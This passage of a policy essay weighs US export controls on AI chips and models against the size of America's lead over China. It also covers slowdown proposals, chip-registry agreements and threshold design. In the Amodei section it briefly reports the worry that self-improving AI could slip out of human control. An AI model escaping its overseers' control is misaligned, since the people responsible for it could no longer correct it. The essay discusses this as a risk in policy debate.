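Several American commentators think the June ban helped China. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says more cautiously that countries may choose Chinese AI over American AI. Chinese models led on OpenRouter in July, but they were already cheap before the ban, so their lead doesn't show how many customers switched because of the ban.

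The timing is another reason not to give denial too much credit for national AI programmes. The UAE released its largest Falcon model in 2023, Britain and the EU announced their main programmes in early 2025, and CNAS had finished counting national projects before Anthropic received its letter. The Diffusion Rule can't have deprived anyone of chips, because the government never enforced it, but middle-tier governments did learn from it that the United States was willing to ration chips. The June ban probably made existing programmes easier to fund, and Macron's promise of more money is the clearest example.

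Five months is too short to see the full effect. Europe built Galileo after the United States showed that it could degrade or deny satellite navigation, but Galileo's first services began only in 2016, 16 years after Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary during the Snowden revelations of 2013, recalls that distrust of American surveillance also lasted for years. European courts have since struck down two data-transfer agreements with the United States. But American companies still dominate the world's cloud market, so lasting distrust doesn't always produce a competitor.

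On present evidence, restricting access to American chips and models has encouraged other countries to acquire the ability to run near-frontier models, but has had little visible effect on their ability to develop them. American supply has probably done more than American restrictions to help countries run these models. The Gulf's data centres exist because Washington approved the chip exports, and the governments that now want a fallback will mostly buy Nvidia hardware to run Chinese models.

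## How strict controls should be if the lead is long, short or gone

According to the earlier lag formula, halving a follower's compute delays it by about three months, no matter how far behind it is. The length of the American lead therefore mainly changes the value of an extra month, which depends on when it is gained and how people use it.

### What Amodei wants the lead for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for strict controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He argued that the controls mattered more than before, though DeepSeek's R1 had just convinced many people that they had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China got millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its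 talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and their lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI. He wasn't worried about small leaks, because smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

The outcome so far lies between those two scenarios. Chinese companies will probably own about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, divided among many developers, and their best models trail by about seven months. Chip supply seems to affect when China gets a capability more than whether it does.

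Amodei's reason for wanting a lead has also shifted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps build its successors. He thinks slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" would let developers greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. In a passage that Qian quotes, he adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so they should keep the lead as large as possible. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

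More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories also want to be able to slow AI development, and in July they asked the US government to help build the tools to do so, Fortune (2026) reports.

### Whether the lead is long enough to spend

A lead of seven months can't pay for a slowdown of one or two years. Running the lag formula backwards, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, gives the advantage in compute that each lead requires:

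R = 15^T, where T is the lead in years

A seven-month lead corresponds to an R of about 5, a one-year lead to 15 and a two-year lead to 225. To extend a seven-month lead to one year, controls would have to cut China's effective compute to about a third, and to extend it to two years, to about 1/46.

Stopping China from learning from American models, known as distillation, might achieve the smaller of those cuts. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give them a 13-month lead, but distillation reduces it by about half. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a more optimistic estimate, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

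In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, Washington closes the gaps in chip and cloud controls and cracks down on distillation, and the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months, according to The Decoder. A 12-month lead is plausible if nearly all distillation stops, but 24 months looks unattainable because Chinese developers also learn from published research and buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old.

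An American slowdown would shrink the lead less than it seems, because followers would have less to copy. If American developers halved their pace for a year while China kept its own, the lead would shrink by six months' worth of progress and nearly disappear. If China's pace also fell by a quarter, the lead would shrink by three months' worth. The quarter is only an assumption, but ChinaTalk also concludes that limits on American compute would reduce the lead without eliminating it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese laboratories would wait longer for new outputs to train on.

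### Whether a lead compounds, and who would use it

Suppose a leader's AI triples the speed of its research, and a follower reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes 21 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the gap in ability triples. But the follower then speeds up too, and still reaches each level seven months after the leader. Its lag in time grows only if something keeps it from speeding up as much. If it could only double its pace because it lacked the chips to run automated researchers, its lag would grow by four months a year. Amodei's claim that a lead compounds is therefore plausible, but only while the follower is short of chips.

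Timing matters just as much, because refusing to sell chips sets China back now but could strengthen Huawei by the early 2030s. Strict chip controls are well timed if the decisive period is 2027 or 2028, but could end up helping China if it is 2035. Amodei's forecast has a year left to run, and people who expect powerful AI much later have good reason to weigh the controls differently.

The weakest premise is that Americans would use the lead to be careful. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

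American companies share the lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic are within about two months of each other, so if either slowed down alone, it would fall behind the other long before it fell behind China. Amodei's plan therefore needs an agreement among American developers, and perhaps an exemption from antitrust law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei also admits that a company that gets ahead to set an example speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that getting ahead in this way draws others into the race for superintelligence. Until a law or agreement makes companies slow down, a longer lead over China may just give them more time to compete with each other.

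### Time to adapt, and time to adopt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, doubts that controls can keep a dangerous capability from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that each capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so preventing its spread would take increasingly intrusive controls. In her view, the leader gets an "adaptation buffer", the time society has to prepare between the first model with a capability and that capability becoming widely available.

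The value of a longer buffer depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix 15 per cent of the remaining software flaws each month, they have fixed 68 per cent after seven months and 73 per cent after eight. If they fix 1 per cent a month, the eighth month raises the total from 7 to 8 per cent. Funding repairs can therefore matter more than another month of delay. The buffer for hacking was short in 2026. Within about six months of Claude Mythos Preview's limited launch, Anthropic was comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with it.

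Some threats are much harder to adapt to than software flaws. Governments may need years to prepare for a new biological weapon, and they have no quick fix for a rival army with better weapons. Amodei worries mainly about military dominance, so Toner's argument answers only part of his case. It does apply to most criminal misuse, where open-weight models end the buffer no matter how few chips China has.

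Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions how much being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools across many industries and training large numbers of mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to wider use. On this evidence, a seven-month lead at the frontier is a small advantage in a contest that lasts decades. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, Ding accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the contest as dogma and ignoring contrary evidence.

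The best reply is that AI may be able to design its successors and train its own operators, which machine tools couldn't do. If so, adoption could take far less time than it did in Ding's cases. Armies and intelligence services can also use a new hacking ability long before most factories have reorganised around AI.

Spreading AI through an economy takes many chips to run the models, so Ding's history gives a reason to restrict chips like the H20, which is good at running models, as tightly as chips for training. It is a clearer argument against controls that slow adoption at home or among allies, as the AI Diffusion Rule could have done.

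### Whether controls prevent an agreement

The state newspaper China Daily responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that zero-sum racing makes it harder to cooperate on AI's risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper has an interest in looser controls, but some Western critics agree. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have used the idea of a race to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and that this has damaged cooperation. Anthropic itself says that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

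A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models a race between two players. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that in the model the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing could do more to prevent a sprint than another chip rule. But the model also includes the capability gap, so a very wide gap might discourage a sprint, though seven months is probably too narrow.

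History suggests that controls and agreements can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreement on missiles in 1972, while CoCom was still restricting exports to the Soviet bloc. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents while the chip controls remained in force. But SALT is a limited precedent, as the New Indian Express column explains. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

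Stricter controls could also lead Beijing to restrict rare earths again. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Chips are a natural basis for an agreement because inspectors can count them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether countries followed them. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed, and a country that failed could be reassessed once it complied.

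Belfield would get there in four steps:

1. Chipmakers and large buyers record each advanced chip and its owner in a registry.
2. Auditors check a random sample, and the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members make further sales depend on the agency's safeguards.

The threat would work because buyers can't rely on stockpiles for long. A developer that doesn't get each new generation of chips soon falls behind. Only a few states would have to take part, since many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 makers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list.

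Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, divide countries into haves and have-nots, and perhaps antagonise China. He replies that the present controls already encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to earn access. That offer would be worth less to China as Huawei's output grows. It would also be hard to make now, because Congress is about to turn the ban on Blackwell sales into law. The agreement may suit the Gulf states better, because they want American chips and have no close substitute.

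Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also treat chips somewhat like nuclear material in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to know where advanced chips are and keep them from terrorists and rogue states, a goal they think China shares. But they don't expect the United States or China to let the other dominate through AI. If one state seemed close to doing so, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

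If they are right, pursuing Amodei's lasting lead would be dangerous, because China might attack before the lead became permanent. The main objection is that a rival can't easily tell when to strike, because AI progress is gradual and partly secret. The work can also move between data centres, and an attack could start a war. Their tracking proposal doesn't depend on this theory of deterrence, and it would help enforce both existing controls and Belfield's agreement.

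### Which controls still work

| Control | One clear leader | Two near-equals | Many developers | Who must cooperate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Works, over years | Works, over years | Works while toolmakers stay few | Netherlands, Japan | Disputes with allies |
| AI chips | Adds months to the lag | Adds months if the rival lacks its own chips | Works better as a condition than as a ban | Taiwan, South Korea, transit countries | Lost sales, a protected market for Huawei |
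| Rented compute | Limits large training runs | Limits large training runs | Customers change provider | Host countries, cloud companies | Idle data centres |
| Model access | Denies a real capability | Delays some skills by months | Almost no effect | Every frontier developer | Customers' trust |

With a clear lead of well over a year, the United States could be stricter about machines than about chips. An extra month of lead would be worth less, so it could sell older chips to China in return for location tracking, and stop if the lead shrank. Stopping sales of lithography machines at that point would be too late. Qian finds that no lead ever feels large enough, so officials would have to state in advance the lead at which they would relax chip controls.

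The United States now leads by about seven months, which is between a long lead and a short one, and each month matters more in this range. Controls on chips and compute rental take effect soonest, and officials can relax them in exchange for Chinese concessions. Controls on chipmaking equipment protect the lead in the 2030s. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in the gap. Anthropic benefits from weaker competitors, but the compute figures support the claim. Restrictions on models should for now cover only suspected distillers and new hacking abilities, because most users can switch to a model only a few months older.

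If the lead disappears, the right response depends on why. If Chinese developers have caught up by using scarce chips better, restricting their supply would still slow them, so there would still be a case for chip controls. If they have caught up because Chinese factories make enough good chips, refusing to sell to them would achieve little and lose revenue. Officials should therefore judge chip controls by how many good chips China can make, rather than by how its models rank on leaderboards.

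If there were many developers, a ban would have to cover more buyers and would send more of them to other suppliers. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, and that the US government hurried to make a counteroffer. Selling chips on Belfield's terms would probably achieve more than refusing to sell them, as long as most developers still wanted American hardware.

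### How a fixed threshold ages

The chip threshold of 4,800 TPP was about 30 per cent of the best chip's TPP in 2022. The table assumes that the best chip's TPP starts at 16,000 that year and doubles every two years, which is somewhat slower than Nvidia's actual progress. It compares the fixed threshold with one that stays at 30 per cent of the best chip's TPP. The lags come from the same formula and assume that the follower buys as many chips as the leader, but only the best chips the threshold allows.

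| Year | Best chip (TPP) | Fixed limit as share of best | Lag under fixed limit | Moving limit (TPP) | Lag under moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16,000 | 30% | 5 months | 4,800 | 5 months |
| 2026 | 64,000 | 7.5% | 11 months | 19,200 | 5 months |
| 2030 | 256,000 | 1.9% | 18 months | 76,800 | 5 months |

A fixed limit thus gets stricter each year without anyone deciding that it should. It also begins to cover ordinary hardware, whereas Belfield's agreement would cover fewer than one chip in 400,000. Its effect on China weakens once Chinese chips exceed the limit. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as the H200 and scores roughly 8,000 TPP, so the 4,800 TPP limit now restricts how many such chips China has more than how good they are.

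The fixed limit loosens over time if the aim is to keep a particular capability from spreading. In 2026, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 107,000 chips at the fixed limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same result in 2030 would take 1/81 as many operations, or about 1,300 chips. Under the moving limit, the number of chips falls from about 27,000 in 2026 to about 80 in 2030. Neither limit keeps a given capability out of reach for long, which supports Toner's view that controls buy time.

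A moving limit suits the narrower aim of keeping a rival a set distance behind. The American AI Diffusion Rule used one for models, exempting any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. For chips, the law would have to define "best" carefully, or Nvidia could raise its own export limit by announcing a faster processor. It would also need a cap on quantity, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. Under the January policy's cap of half the quantity sold to American customers, a follower that relied on chips with 30 per cent of the best chip's performance would trail by about eight months.
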